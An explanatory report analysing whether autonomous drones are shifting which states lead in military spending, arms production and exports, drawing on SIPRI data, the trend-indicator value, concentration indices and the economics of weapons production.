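# Will autonomous weapons change which states dominate arms spending, production and exports?

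## What are autonomous weapons, and how are spending, exports and production counted?

Autonomous weapons use software to carry out some tasks, such as navigating or recognising a target, without continuous human control. Most of those in use today are drones, and many are cheap compared with the aircraft, tanks and warships on which armed forces have long spent their equipment budgets. The industry that makes those older weapons is concentrated. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), five states accounted for 58 per cent of world military spending in 2025. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues 2026) found that five states also supplied 70 per cent of major arms exports in 2021–25. If a small company or a middle-sized state can now build a weapon that destroys a tank, that concentration might weaken, which could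 mean at least three different things.

### Between states, between companies, within a budget

A shift between states happens when one country's share of world spending, exports or production rises and another's falls. Such a shift can happen without drones. Italy's arms exports grew by 157 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, and the deliveries that George and colleagues list are traditional weapons: warships and combat aircraft for Qatar, and combat aircraft for Kuwait.

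Arms revenue can shift between companies without changing any state's share of production. The two fastest-growing firms in SIPRI's ranking of the 100 largest arms companies are Anduril Industries, whose arms revenue rose by 115 per cent in 2025, and Palantir Technologies, up 67 per cent. Both are American and specialise in military AI. If Anduril took a contract from Lockheed Martin, the world's largest arms maker and also American, the American share of world production would not change. A state's share can even fall while its military AI companies grow. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American share of the Top 100's revenue fell to a record low that year.

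The mix of weapons within one country's budget can also change. As its invasion of Ukraine became a war of attrition, Russia moved towards buying large volumes of cheaper weapons, and drones partly made up for the aircraft and armoured vehicles it had lost. SIPRI still estimates that Russian military spending rose by 5.9 per cent in 2025. A defence ministry might also buy its drones from the same firm that used to sell it fighters, which would change the mix of weapons without changing the ranking of companies.

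People often treat evidence for one of these changes as if it settled another. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent. Fedorov was calling for an "Army of Robots" at the time, so he is not a neutral source. Even if his figure is right, it measures only the share of strikes by weapon type in one war, not who made the drones, who paid for them or whether any country gained export share.

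### Drones and degrees of autonomy

A drone, or uncrewed system, is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no person aboard, whether a person or software steers it. An autonomous system is an uncrewed system whose software does some of the work without continuous human control, so autonomy comes in degrees. A small quadcopter that a soldier in video goggles flies into a trench has little or no autonomy. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it strikes its target. If it can first circle over an area and wait, it is also called a loitering munition. Drones are usually contrasted with crewed platforms, which are weapon carriers with people aboard, such as fighters, warships and tanks.

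Weapons fielded in 2026 have some autonomy, and more than they had a year or two ago. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones in combat with software that navigates, recognises targets and guides the drones to them, according to McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*. McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist, calls these drones semi-autonomous and adds that fully autonomous ones do not yet dominate the battlefield. The main practical reason for the software is jamming. A remotely steered drone is nearly useless once an enemy cuts its radio link or satellite signal, but one that can navigate by itself may still reach its target. A Ukrainian news agency's report, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), similarly says that AI helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

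According to the newest evidence, from Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator. This is probably consistent with the September accounts, since a few designs can have an ability that most fielded drones lack. It is unclear how many strikes these designs account for. Most of the evidence so far therefore concerns cheap drones with partial autonomy, and any effect of full autonomy on who buys and sells arms would be too recent to show up in annual statistics.

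### How the arms market works

Governments are the only lawful buyers of most major weapons. They also license exports, so a company needs its own government's permission to sell a missile abroad. The home government is usually the bigger customer too. SIPRI's *Frequently asked questions* explain that most of the world's spending on military equipment goes to producers in the buyer's own country, and that arms companies, especially American ones, very often earn most of their arms revenue at home. The largest sellers are prime contractors, which contract directly with a government for a whole weapon system and manage its suppliers. Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues found that six of them took 68 per cent of the arms revenue of the American companies in the Top 100 in 2025. Prime contractors compete for few, large orders. George and colleagues counted 466 F-35 fighters on order or preselected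 for order by twelve European states at the end of 2025, of which only 39 were new that year. A firm that loses a contest of that size may wait a very long time for the next one. Cheap drones lower the cost of making a weapon, but the maker still has to find a government that wants it and, for a foreign sale, get its own government's permission.

### SIPRI's three measures

Most international comparisons of the arms business use data from SIPRI, which keeps separate databases for what states spend, what they transfer to each other and what companies earn.

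**Military expenditure** is the broadest measure. It covers pay and pensions, operations and maintenance, procurement, research and development, bases, and military aid. It leaves out civil defence and the costs of past military activity, such as veterans' benefits. SIPRI counts aid as the donor's spending, including what the donor pays to replace equipment it has given away, but not the estimated value of the donated stock. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* for its military expenditure database describe this as an input measure, with no direct relation to military capability. It is also a poor guide to arms purchases. SIPRI estimates that weapons and other specifically military equipment, including the research behind them, generally make up no more than a third of military spending, and much less in countries that do not produce arms.

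**Arms revenue** is what companies earn from selling military goods and services to military customers at home and abroad. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* for the arms industry limits this to goods and services with a specifically military purpose. That excludes fuel, office computers and boots, but includes military information technology, maintenance, training and intelligence services. The definition is hard to apply. Some figures reflect only what a company regards as the defence share of its business, and SIPRI warns that comparability between companies is limited.

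**The trend-indicator value (TIV)** measures the volume of major arms that states deliver to one another, whether as sales or gifts. Its purpose is to represent the transfer of military resources, and the price in the contract plays no part in it. SIPRI starts from a core set of weapons whose unit production costs it knows. It then places every other weapon by comparison with the core set, looking at weight, speed, range, payload, electronics and year of production, among other things. After that the arithmetic is simple:

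TIV of a delivery = number of items × value of one new item × condition factor

The condition factor is 1 for a new weapon, 0.66 for a used one that the supplier has significantly refurbished or modified, and 0.4 for any other used one. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* for arms transfers gives examples from 2025 deliveries. The United States delivered six new F-15 fighters to Qatar. SIPRI values each at 75 million, so the delivery counts as 450 million. France delivered four second-hand Rafale fighters to Croatia. SIPRI values a new Rafale at 55 million, so each used one counts as 22 million (0.4 × 55 million) and the four as 88 million. SIPRI records weapons when they arrive, not when the contract is signed, and reports deliveries in five-year periods because they vary a lot from year to year.

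The three measures should not be added together. Suppose a government pays a foreign company $500 million for aircraft. The money counts towards both the buyer's military expenditure and the seller's arms revenue, quite possibly in different years. When the aircraft arrive, they also count towards the exporting state's TIV, at a value that does not depend on the price paid. Adding the three measures would count the purchase twice in dollars and then add a number that is not in dollars. SIPRI specifically warns against comparing the TIV with military expenditure, sales values or the value of export licences.

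### What the figures leave out

The TIV covers only what SIPRI defines as major arms. A reusable drone qualifies as an aircraft only if it weighs at least 150 kg fully loaded. An earlier edition of SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, with examples from 2021, set the threshold at 20 kg, and that figure still circulates. SIPRI's policy is to backdate changes of method, so the higher threshold should not create a false break in the series, but it does remove a large class of battlefield drones from the count.

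SIPRI counts one-way attack drones, including loitering munitions, as missiles, and it sets no minimum weight for powered guided missiles. Russia's recorded imports therefore include one-way attack drones from Iran. Somewhat oddly, a 10 kg drone that explodes on its target counts as a major weapon, while a 100 kg drone that drops a bomb and flies home does not. The classification does have some logic. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* notes that better guidance and propulsion are making one-way attack drones progressively more like short-range missiles.

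Applied to the things a drone industry might sell abroad, SIPRI's current rules give roughly the following:

| Export | Does it add to the TIV? |
|---|---|
| Reusable drone, 150 kg or more | Yes, as an aircraft |
| Reusable drone, under 150 kg | No |
| One-way attack drone or loitering munition | Yes, as a missile |
| Ground robot without built-in armour or a major weapon | No |
| Small motors, cameras, batteries, chips | No |
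| Targeting or navigation software on its own | No |
| Licence to build a major weapon abroad | Yes, as the buyer receives the weapons |
| Other technology transfers, repair, support | No |

Uncrewed boats are counted only if they meet the criteria for ships. A vessel under 100 tonnes counts if it carries torpedoes, guided missiles or a large gun, or if its top speed in kilometres per hour multiplied by its tonnage is at least 3,500. A reusable five-tonne boat that does 80 km/h scores 400, so it counts only if it carries one of those weapons.

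Components are a larger gap. SIPRI counts some big ones, such as engines for combat aircraft and large transports, but not the parts that go into a small drone. Two British engines for tanker aircraft, for example, added 12 million TIV in 2025. When two or more states build a weapon together, SIPRI records the delivery as coming from the state that did the final assembly. A country that supplies motors and electronics to other countries' drone factories could therefore be central to the trade but have almost no TIV recorded.

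SIPRI counts weapons built under licence as transfers only if it counts that type of weapon. Australia received two self-propelled guns in 2025 that it had built at home under licence from a South Korean company, and SIPRI counts them as a transfer worth 9 million. A licence to build a small reusable drone would add nothing to the total, because SIPRI doesn't count such drones. Agreements to share know-how, like those Ukraine now offers its partners, would also add nothing unless major arms came with them.

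Software mostly counts towards military expenditure and arms revenue rather than TIV. In 2025, a Palantir contract to supply the US Army with AI-enabled software grew by $795 million. That money counts towards American military expenditure as the army spends it and towards Palantir's arms revenue as the company earns it. If Palantir sold the same software to an ally, the American TIV would not change.

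If a state exported 20,000 reusable drones in a year, each weighing 40 kg loaded and costing $50,000, the buyers would pay $1 billion. The exporter's TIV would be zero because each drone weighs less than 150 kg, while a state that delivered one new fighter of the F-15's value would get 75 million. If twenty firms split the drone revenue equally, each would earn $50 million, far too little to enter the Top 100, where Palantir ranked 93rd with $1.4 billion. The drone exports would be missing from both rankings and would appear only as an unlabelled part of the buyers' military expenditure.

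If the same drones were one-way attack drones, SIPRI's rules would include them, but probably at a low weight, because the TIV starts from production cost. If SIPRI gave one such drone a TIV of 0.03 million (a made-up figure), 2,500 of them would equal one F-15. SIPRI could also miss some deals, and small drone shipments are presumably easier to miss than the sale of a frigate. It works from open sources such as newspapers, company reports and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, and it records a deal only when it has reliable information that a buyer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun.

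The TIV also excludes small arms, apart from portable guided missiles. Small Arms Survey's *Global update* put authorised exports of small arms at $9.2 billion in 2024.

Official export statistics, which are measured in money, might capture some of what the TIV misses, but governments define "arms" differently, and some report the licences they issue while others report orders or deliveries. The United States and the United Kingdom publish figures for agreements and licences but not for actual exports, and China publishes no total of any kind. SIPRI could say only that the world arms trade was worth at least $112 billion in 2020 and that the true figure was likely higher.

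SIPRI's expenditure totals can't show shifts within a budget because they aren't broken down by type of weapon, or even by broad category, and no comprehensive database of that sort exists. SIPRI researchers found that 99 of the 175 states with armed forces published a breakdown of their 2021 military budgets into at least three categories, such as personnel, operations and procurement. The level of detail ranged from a single figure for Kazakhstan to 166 pages for Germany. Finding out whether drones are displacing tanks therefore means going through national budget documents one by one, and those of Russia and Iran, two of the countries that matter most for drones, are among the hardest to read. SIPRI estimates that about 79 per cent of Russia's National Defence budget for 2025 was a classified residual. Iran pays for parts of its drone and missile programmes outside its official military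 budget, often with oil revenue, so even a full breakdown of that budget would miss them.

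## Which states spend, produce and export the most?

The United States leads on all three of SIPRI's measures. In 2025 it accounted for 33 per cent of world military spending, and its companies earned 46 per cent of the arms revenue of the world's 100 largest arms makers. In 2021–25 it supplied 42 per cent of major arms exports. Its shares of spending and revenue have fallen since 2020, but its share of exports was six percentage points higher in 2021–25 than in 2016–20.

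### Spending

SIPRI lists these as the ten largest spenders of 2025. An asterisk marks an estimate.

| State | Spending ($ billion) | Share of world | Share of GDP, 2025 (2016) | Real change, 2016–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | 33% | 3.1% (3.4%) | +11% |
| China* | 336 | 12% | 1.7% (1.7%) | +62% |
| Russia* | 190 | 6.6% | 7.5% (5.4%) | +96% |
| Germany | 114 | 3.9% | 2.3% (1.1%) | +118% |
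| India | 92.1 | 3.2% | 2.3% (2.5%) | +39% |
| United Kingdom | 89.0 | 3.1% | 2.4% (2.0%) | +32% |
| Ukraine* | 84.1 | 2.9% | 40% (3.7%) | +1,501% |
| Saudi Arabia* | 83.2 | 2.9% | 6.5% (9.2%) | +12% |
| France | 68.0 | 2.4% | 2.0% (1.9%) | +21% |
| Japan | 62.2 | 2.2% | 1.4% (0.9%) | +61% |
| World | 2,887 | 100% | 2.5% (2.2%) | +41% |

These ten states made up 72 per cent of the world total, and the top fifteen made up 80 per cent. The United States spent 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times a year earlier, but this fall probably overstates the change in American military strength. US spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025 mainly because Congress allocated the Pentagon no new supplementary money for military aid to Ukraine or Israel. Such money counts as US spending, and between 2022 and 2025 Congress had allocated the Pentagon $127 billion of it for Ukraine.

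The longer trend depends less on aid. American spending grew by 11 per cent over the decade, while the world's grew by 41 per cent. Europe's spending doubled, and its share of the world total rose by 11 percentage points to 30 per cent. Russia and Ukraine account for much of that increase, but spending in Central and Western Europe also rose by 81 per cent. China's spending grew by 62 per cent but did not rise as a share of its GDP, so its growing share of world spending comes mostly from economic growth.

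Drones have had no clear effect on this ranking. Russia and Ukraine have bought very large numbers of them, but their budgets grew because they are at war. Cheap weapons might even hold a budget down, and SIPRI describes Russia's turn towards them as an attempt to limit costs. India and Pakistan both used drones in their brief conflict of May 2025. India then raised its capital spending on military aircraft to 50 per cent above the original budget, but SIPRI doesn't split that figure between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In the United States, the Columbia and Virginia submarine programmes received $23.8 billion in 2025, about as much as Brazil spent on its entire armed forces.

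Türkiye and Iran are well-known drone exporters but fairly modest spenders. Türkiye ranked 18th with $30 billion, and Iran ranked 38th with $7.4 billion, although Iran's official budget understates its total. Exporting drones has not moved either country far up this list.

Governments have already planned some of the next decade's growth in military spending. NATO's members agreed in June 2025 to raise their spending target from 2 to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. Germany has pledged to reach 3.5 per cent by 2029 and has exempted military spending above 1 per cent of GDP from its constitutional limit on borrowing. In 2025, 3.5 per cent of Germany's GDP was roughly $175 billion, not far below what SIPRI estimates Russia spent that year. Governments may not meet these targets, but Europe's share of world spending is likely to keep rising for reasons that have little to do with which weapons are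 cheap.

### Production

No database records the value of all the arms each state produces, so the usual substitute is the revenue of the 100 largest arms companies, grouped by headquarters location. The regional totals below come from Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues. The totals for Japan and South Korea come from Xinhua's *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026), and Israel's comes from ABC News' *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026). Both outlets reported the same SIPRI data.

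| Home of the companies | Companies in the Top 100 | Arms revenue, 2025 ($ billion) | Share | Real change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 | 352 | 46% | +3.6% |
| Europe without Russia | 27 | 182 | 24% | +13% |
| Asia and Oceania | 23 | 146 | 19% | +7.0% |
| – Japan | 6 | 17.7 | 2.3% | +23% |
| – South Korea | 4 | 16.3 | 2.1% | +18% |
| Russia | 2 | 45.5 | 5.9% | +21% |
| Middle East | 9 | 39.0 | 5.1% | +12% |
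| – Israel | 3 | 20 | 2.6% | +12% |
| All, including one Canadian company | 100 | 766 | 100% | +7.7% |

China is the largest arms producer in Asia. SIPRI's yearbook summary (2026) puts the combined arms revenue of eight Chinese companies at $88.3 billion in 2024, down 10 per cent from the previous year. Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues report growth of 3.2 per cent in 2025. That implies a little over $90 billion, or about 12 per cent of the Top 100 total, though data revisions or a change in the companies included could shift the figure somewhat. ABC News describes the growth as an apparent rebound from disruption linked to corruption investigations.

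Russia's total is probably too low. SIPRI included only two Russian companies in the 2024 ranking because it lacked data on the others, and the 2025 ranking also has two. The table also groups companies by headquarters, so weapons that a British company makes in an American factory count as British. This makes the table better evidence of who controls production than of where it happens.

The American share was 51 per cent in 2020, when 43 US companies made the ranking. American companies' revenue is still growing, but more slowly than that of other countries' companies. SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) reports that European companies contributed most to the increase in 2025. Calculated from the growth rates, their revenue rose by about $21 billion, out of a total increase of roughly $55 billion, while American companies' revenue rose by about $12 billion.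 SIPRI attributes the European growth to demand created by the war in Ukraine and to rising European military budgets.

Makers of armoured vehicles, ammunition and missiles had some of the largest increases. The AI specialists Anduril and Palantir grew faster, but together they earned only $3.4 billion, or 0.4 per cent of the Top 100's revenue, so they barely slowed the decline in the American share. The United States dominates production less than it did, mostly because Europe, Japan, South Korea and Russia are making more arms of every kind. Production capacity is likely to keep growing in both Europe and the United States. Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues found that at least 39 companies in the ranking had recently expanded production, were expanding it or planned to, including 15 in Europe and 13 in the United States.

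### Exports

Exports have changed more than spending or production. George and colleagues identified 66 states that supplied major arms in 2021–25. The eleven largest were:

| Exporter | Share, 2021–25 | Share, 2016–20 | Change in volume | Largest customer, with its share of the exporter's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | 36% | +27% | Saudi Arabia, 12% |
| France | 9.8% | 8.8% | +21% | India, 24% |
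| Russia | 6.8% | 21% | −64% | India, 48% |
| Germany | 5.7% | 5.4% | +15% | Ukraine, 24% |
| China | 5.6% | 5.5% | +11% | Pakistan, 61% |
| Italy | 5.1% | 2.2% | +157% | Qatar, 26% |
| Israel | 4.4% | 3.1% | +56% | India, 29% |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | 3.3% | +13% | Qatar, 31% |
| South Korea | 3.0% | 2.6% | +24% | Poland, 58% |
| Spain | 2.3% | 2.4% | +6.7% | Saudi Arabia, 28% |
| Türkiye | 1.8% | 0.9% | +122% | Pakistan, 16% |

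**The fall in Russia's arms exports** is the biggest change in the table. George and colleagues attribute it largely to lower deliveries to Algeria, China and Egypt. All three also bought much less overall, and their combined share of world arms imports fell from 15.3 per cent in 2016–20 to 4.8 per cent in 2021–25. China's imports fell by 72 per cent as it made more of its own weapons. Egypt's fell by half, and its three main suppliers are now France, Germany and Italy. Algeria's fell by 78 per cent, but the true fall may be smaller because Algeria is often secretive about its purchases and there are unverified reports of new deals with Russia.

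India is still Russia's largest customer, but it has been moving towards France, Israel and the United States for a decade. Russia supplied 70 per cent of India's arms imports in 2011–15, 51 per cent in 2016–20 and 40 per cent in 2021–25. That shift began well before cheap drones became prominent in Ukraine, and SIPRI does not attribute Russia's decline to customers choosing drones over Russian aircraft or tanks.

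**Europe's arms imports more than tripled**, and its share of the world total rose from 12 per cent in the earlier period to 33 per cent. Ukraine's share alone rose from 0.1 to 9.7 per cent. Other European buyers were responding to a perceived threat from Russia and, according to George and colleagues, to doubts about whether the United States would defend them. Even so, European NATO members got 58 per cent of their imports from the United States, the same share as before, and the volume more than doubled. SIPRI's *Global arms flows jump nearly 10 per cent as European demand soars* (2026) reports that they continued to buy American combat aircraft and long-range air defence systems in particular.

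Drones may have indirectly affected arms exports, since states buy air defences partly to shoot down drones and missiles. Israel has benefited from strong demand for its air defence systems, and Germany took 21 per cent of Israel's arms exports. But SIPRI doesn't estimate how much of this demand comes from drones rather than ballistic missiles or aircraft, which would be difficult because many systems can engage more than one kind of target.

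**South Korea's sales to Poland** made up 58 per cent of its arms exports. Poland's arms imports rose more than ninefold, and South Korea supplied 47 per cent of them, slightly more than the United States. South Korea's own arms imports fell by 54 per cent, partly because it can now design and build more of its own weapons. South Korea is probably the best recent example of a middle-sized state becoming an important arms exporter. Drones seem to have contributed little to this, because its undelivered orders are mainly for armoured vehicles, artillery and tanks.

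The direct effect of drones on export shares can't have been large, at least among the weapons SIPRI counts. Türkiye, Israel, China and Iran are the established exporters most often associated with drones. Their combined share rose by 2.5 percentage points, from 9.6 to 12.1 per cent. Drones are very unlikely to explain all of that gain, given Israel's air defence sales, and it was smaller than Italy's gain of 2.9 points, which came largely from warships and combat aircraft. Iran's exports grew fastest of the four, by 395 per cent, and 73 per cent of them, including one-way attack drones, went to Russia. But Iran supplied only 0.3 per cent of the world total. Ukraine also supplied 0.3 per cent, down from 1.0 per cent in 2016–20, despite having more experience of drone warfare than almost any other state.

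### Have exports become more concentrated?

One way to answer this is with the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the suppliers:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If one state supplied everything, H would be 100², or 10,000. If a hundred states each supplied 1 per cent, H would be 100. Squaring gives large suppliers much more weight than small ones. Using the shares that George and colleagues give for 25 exporters, and writing out only the largest five in each period:

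2016–20: 36² + 21² + 8.8² + 5.5² + 5.4² + … = 1,296 + 441 + 77 + 30 + 29 + … ≈ 1,920

2021–25: 42² + 9.8² + 6.8² + 5.7² + 5.6² + … = 1,764 + 96 + 46 + 32 + 31 + … ≈ 2,050

Exporters outside the 25 supply only about 2 per cent of the total in either period, so including them would add at most a few points to H. Dividing 10,000 by H gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration, which was 5.2 in 2016–20 and 4.9 in 2021–25. Exports of major arms therefore became slightly more concentrated while drone use spread quickly.

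Rounding alone doesn't explain the rise. SIPRI rounds shares above 10 per cent to whole numbers, so the American share of 42 per cent could be anything from 41.5 to 42.5. If we allow for this in the American and Russian figures, H rose by between 30 and 230 points. Military aid to Ukraine doesn't explain the rise either. It made up 9.4 per cent of American exports, but the United States supplied about the same share of Ukraine's imports (41 per cent) as of everyone else's, so leaving Ukraine out of the world total would hardly change the American share.

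The choice of measure matters more. The five largest exporters supplied about 77 per cent of the total in 2016–20 and 70 per cent in 2021–25, so exports became less concentrated by this measure. The two measures give different results because the American gain added 468 points to H, while Russia's fall subtracted 395. If the United States is excluded and the other exporters' shares are recalculated as parts of the remaining total, H falls from about 1,520 in the earlier period to about 850 in the later one. That is equivalent to going from between six and seven equal suppliers to nearly twelve.

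So a buyer avoiding American weapons had a less concentrated group of suppliers in 2021–25 than five years earlier. Most of this change came from Russia's decline and from the growth of Italy, Israel, South Korea and others that sell mainly traditional weapons. The change also stayed largely within one group of allies, as states in North America and Western Europe together supplied 74 per cent of exports in 2021–25, up from 62 per cent.

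The index also has two weaknesses that matter especially for drones. First, it is insensitive to small exporters. When Türkiye doubled its share, this added between two and three points to H. Second, because the index is based on the TIV, it would miss any large trade in light reusable drones, components or software that has grown up among many small suppliers. The calculation can show that drones have not yet made the trade in major arms less concentrated, but not how concentrated the drone trade is. It also can't show what would have happened without drones, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine affected demand for both drones and American aircraft.

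### What the order books already settle

Export figures record deliveries, so they lag behind buyers' decisions by years. George and colleagues therefore also list the weapons that customers had on order from the ten largest exporters at the end of 2025, or had selected for a future order. They caution that arms transfers are very difficult to predict, but consider pending deliveries of combat aircraft and major warships especially informative because of their high military value.

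Customers were waiting for 936 combat aircraft from the United States, nearly twice as many as from the other nine exporters combined. France came next with at least 180, followed by China with 90, South Korea with 88, Italy with 69 and Russia with at least 68. The 466 F-35s on order or preselected by European states make up about half of the American backlog. A country that buys a fighter usually needs parts, upgrades and training from the supplier for as long as it flies the aircraft. George and colleagues conclude that the United States will remain by far the largest exporter beyond 2025.

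France also seems well placed. The United Arab Emirates alone had 79 French combat aircraft on order, and India's recent or planned orders include up to 140 more. Russia's prospects look poor in aircraft and warships, but it still had 279 tanks and fire-support vehicles and 43 land-based air defence systems to deliver.

Outside combat aircraft, the order books are less dominated by the United States:

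- **Warships:** Germany had 34 major warships on order and the United Kingdom at least 34, compared with 16 for France and 7 for the United States.
- **Land-based air defence:** Israel led with at least 78 systems, ahead of Germany with at least 66 and the United States with at least 55.
- **Tanks and fire-support vehicles:** South Korea had 820 on order, China 440 and Germany at least 422. The United States had 229.
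- **Artillery:** South Korea had at least 1,114 pieces on order, more than any of the other nine.

These are counts of weapons rather than values, and a submarine is worth far more than a howitzer, so they can't simply be added up to forecast each state's share. Some entries are only preselections, which a new government could drop more easily than a signed contract. Even so, the backlog makes it likely that Germany, the United Kingdom, Israel and South Korea will remain substantial exporters and that the United States will stay well ahead of them.

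SIPRI's list has no category for drones or missiles, and it leaves out Türkiye because it covers only the ten largest exporters. Drone makers may also be able to fill a new order much faster than a shipyard can build a frigate, so export figures for the late 2020s could include many drones ordered after 2025. Those sales would come on top of the aircraft, ships and tanks already on order, so they would have to be very large to change the ranking before 2030.

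## Why do so few states dominate advanced weapons production?

Designing an advanced weapon such as a fighter, testing it and setting up a factory to build it costs a great deal, and the cost is much the same whether the air force buys two hundred or two thousand. Very few states place orders large enough to spread that cost thinly. Money isn't the whole explanation, though, because rich countries have also struggled to build weapons they could easily afford.

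### Fixed costs and long production runs

The average cost of one weapon is:

Unit cost = F ÷ Q + v

F is the fixed cost of design, testing and factories, Q is the number of units built, and v is what each one costs to build after that. As an illustration with made-up numbers, take a fighter that costs $40 billion to develop and another $80 million per aircraft to build:

| Aircraft built | Development cost per aircraft | Unit cost |
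|---|---|---|
| 200 | $200 million | $280 million |
| 400 | $100 million | $180 million |
| 1,000 | $40 million | $120 million |
| 2,000 | $20 million | $100 million |
| 4,000 | $10 million | $90 million |

Unit cost falls most over the first few hundred orders. Doubling production from 200 to 400 cuts it by $100 million, but doubling production from 2,000 to 4,000 cuts it by only $10 million. A producer can therefore reach a tolerable price without matching the United States, but it still needs many hundreds of orders, and most air forces are far too small to place them.

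A state that needs 200 of these fighters would pay $56 billion to develop and build its own. It would pay $20 billion if it could import them for $100 million each, which is what they cost a producer that builds 2,000. Most governments have decided that independence from a foreign supplier isn't worth the extra $36 billion.

Building each aircraft also gets cheaper with practice, as workers make fewer mistakes and engineers find quicker ways to assemble the parts. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported in 1936 that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time total output doubled. The general formula for this **learning curve** is:

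cₙ = c₁ × n^b, where b = log₂(1 − r)

Here c₁ is the cost of building the first unit, cₙ is that of the nth, and r is the proportion by which the cost falls each time n doubles. If r is 15 per cent, b is about −0.23. Going from the 200th aircraft to the 2,000th takes about 3.3 doublings, so if the 200th costs $80 million to build, the 2,000th costs about $47 million, or 58 per cent as much (0.85^3.3 ≈ 0.58). The table holds the building cost constant, so it understates the advantage of a long run.

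Producers can lose what they have learned. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, note that shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90 per cent of their best productivity. The United States stopped making the F-22, its first stealth fighter built for air combat, in 2011. Six years later the US Air Force commissioned a study of what it would cost to restart production. The study estimated $10 billion, even though the country already owned the design. That was about a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft and would have added about $52 million to each one.

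### Why each generation costs more

In the early 1980s Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive, plotted the unit cost of tactical aircraft against the year they entered service. The cost had roughly quadrupled every ten years, much faster than the defence budget had grown. Augustine extended both trends and joked that in 2054 the entire budget would buy a single aircraft.

Fourfold growth in a decade is about 15 per cent a year. Later estimates were lower. In 2006 and 2008, Mark Arena and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that the cost of American warships had risen by 7 to 11 per cent a year over several decades, and the cost of military aircraft by 7 to 12 per cent. These figures include general inflation, which was lower. A cost doubles in ten years at 7 per cent a year and triples at 12 per cent.

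Such comparisons are between quite different old and new aircraft, so part of the increase pays for better performance. Arms competition makes that performance hard to give up, because a fighter that was once good enough may not survive after its enemies improve their air defences. According to Gilli and Gilli, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. They also report that the F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software code, while the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

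The parts also have to work together. A system with n components has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, or about 45,000 for 300 components and about 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, so these counts exaggerate the problem, but they help explain why testing has grown faster than the aircraft.

Rising development costs hurt small producers more than large ones. Suppose two air forces have fixed budgets for the fighter in the table. The smaller has $72 billion, enough for 400 aircraft, and the larger has $200 billion, enough for 2,000. If development costs $50 billion instead of $40 billion, the smaller air force can afford only 275 aircraft at $262 million each, a loss of 31 per cent. The larger can still afford 1,875 at $107 million each, a loss of 6 per cent. After a few generations of such increases, the smaller state may reasonably give up building fighters.

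### Home markets, exports and independence

Exports are the obvious way for a smaller producer to lengthen its production run. In the illustration, selling 200 fighters abroad cuts the unit cost by $100 million for a country that builds 200 for itself, but by only about $2 million for one that builds 2,000. The smaller producer therefore needs exports much more, but the larger one wins them more easily. Its aircraft are cheaper, and foreign buyers can be fairly confident of getting spare parts and upgrades for as long as its own air force flies the same type. Each sale also enlarges the fleet that needs those parts. The clearest current example is the F-35, which has a large backlog of European orders.

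The smaller producer can still compete on price by selling exports well below its average cost of $280 million. Once its own taxpayers have paid for development, any export price above the $80 million building cost brings in money. This is probably partly why countries like France and Sweden can still sell fighters in competition with the United States.

Krause (1992), in *Arms and the State*, built a theory of the whole arms trade around these differences. Krause sorted producers into three tiers by their production base, military research capacity and dependence on exports. The United States and the Soviet Union formed the top tier. Krause's chapter *Second-tier producers and suppliers* treats France as the model for the second tier, whose governments wanted weapons good enough for national independence and global status without overburdening the economy. The third tier consisted of arms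 producers in the developing world that could make only weapons far below the technological frontier, could make just one or two sophisticated systems, or still had to import the critical subsystems. Krause thought movement between tiers was possible but rare.

The experience of second-tier arms producers after the Cold War fits this account. Bitzinger, a specialist in defence industries, found that most countries had to cut their arms industries radically and gave up self-sufficiency for a subordinate role in a more global industry.

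The top tier fits Krause's theory less well. The Soviet Union had dissolved before his book came out, and Russia now supplies a much smaller share of arms exports than it did even in 2016–20. China is a bigger problem. In the early 1990s its experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, which would put its aircraft industry in the third tier by Krause's criteria. By 2020 China had an advanced combat aircraft industry that was outstripping Russia's, according to *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

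Joint production also makes the tiers harder to apply. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that governments, including those of South Korea and the United States, have backed cross-border projects to offset rising research and production costs. A state that makes part of an advanced aircraft and imports the rest can profit well from the arms trade without becoming independent, yet it would still be third-tier under Krause's scheme. The tiers therefore describe reasonably well what states can do alone at a given date, but they are poor predictors of which states will rise.

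In *United States Hegemony and the New Economics of Defense*, Caverley (2007) took the same economics further, arguing that rising costs are good for American power because they drive out competitors faster than they strain the American budget. In Caverley's account, the complexity of modern weapons and their economies of scale tend to produce monopolies. Prime contractors dominate production because they know how to integrate the parts, and they depend heavily on the American market. The US government can therefore influence who gets the weapons, which gives it a political reason to keep spending heavily on military research.

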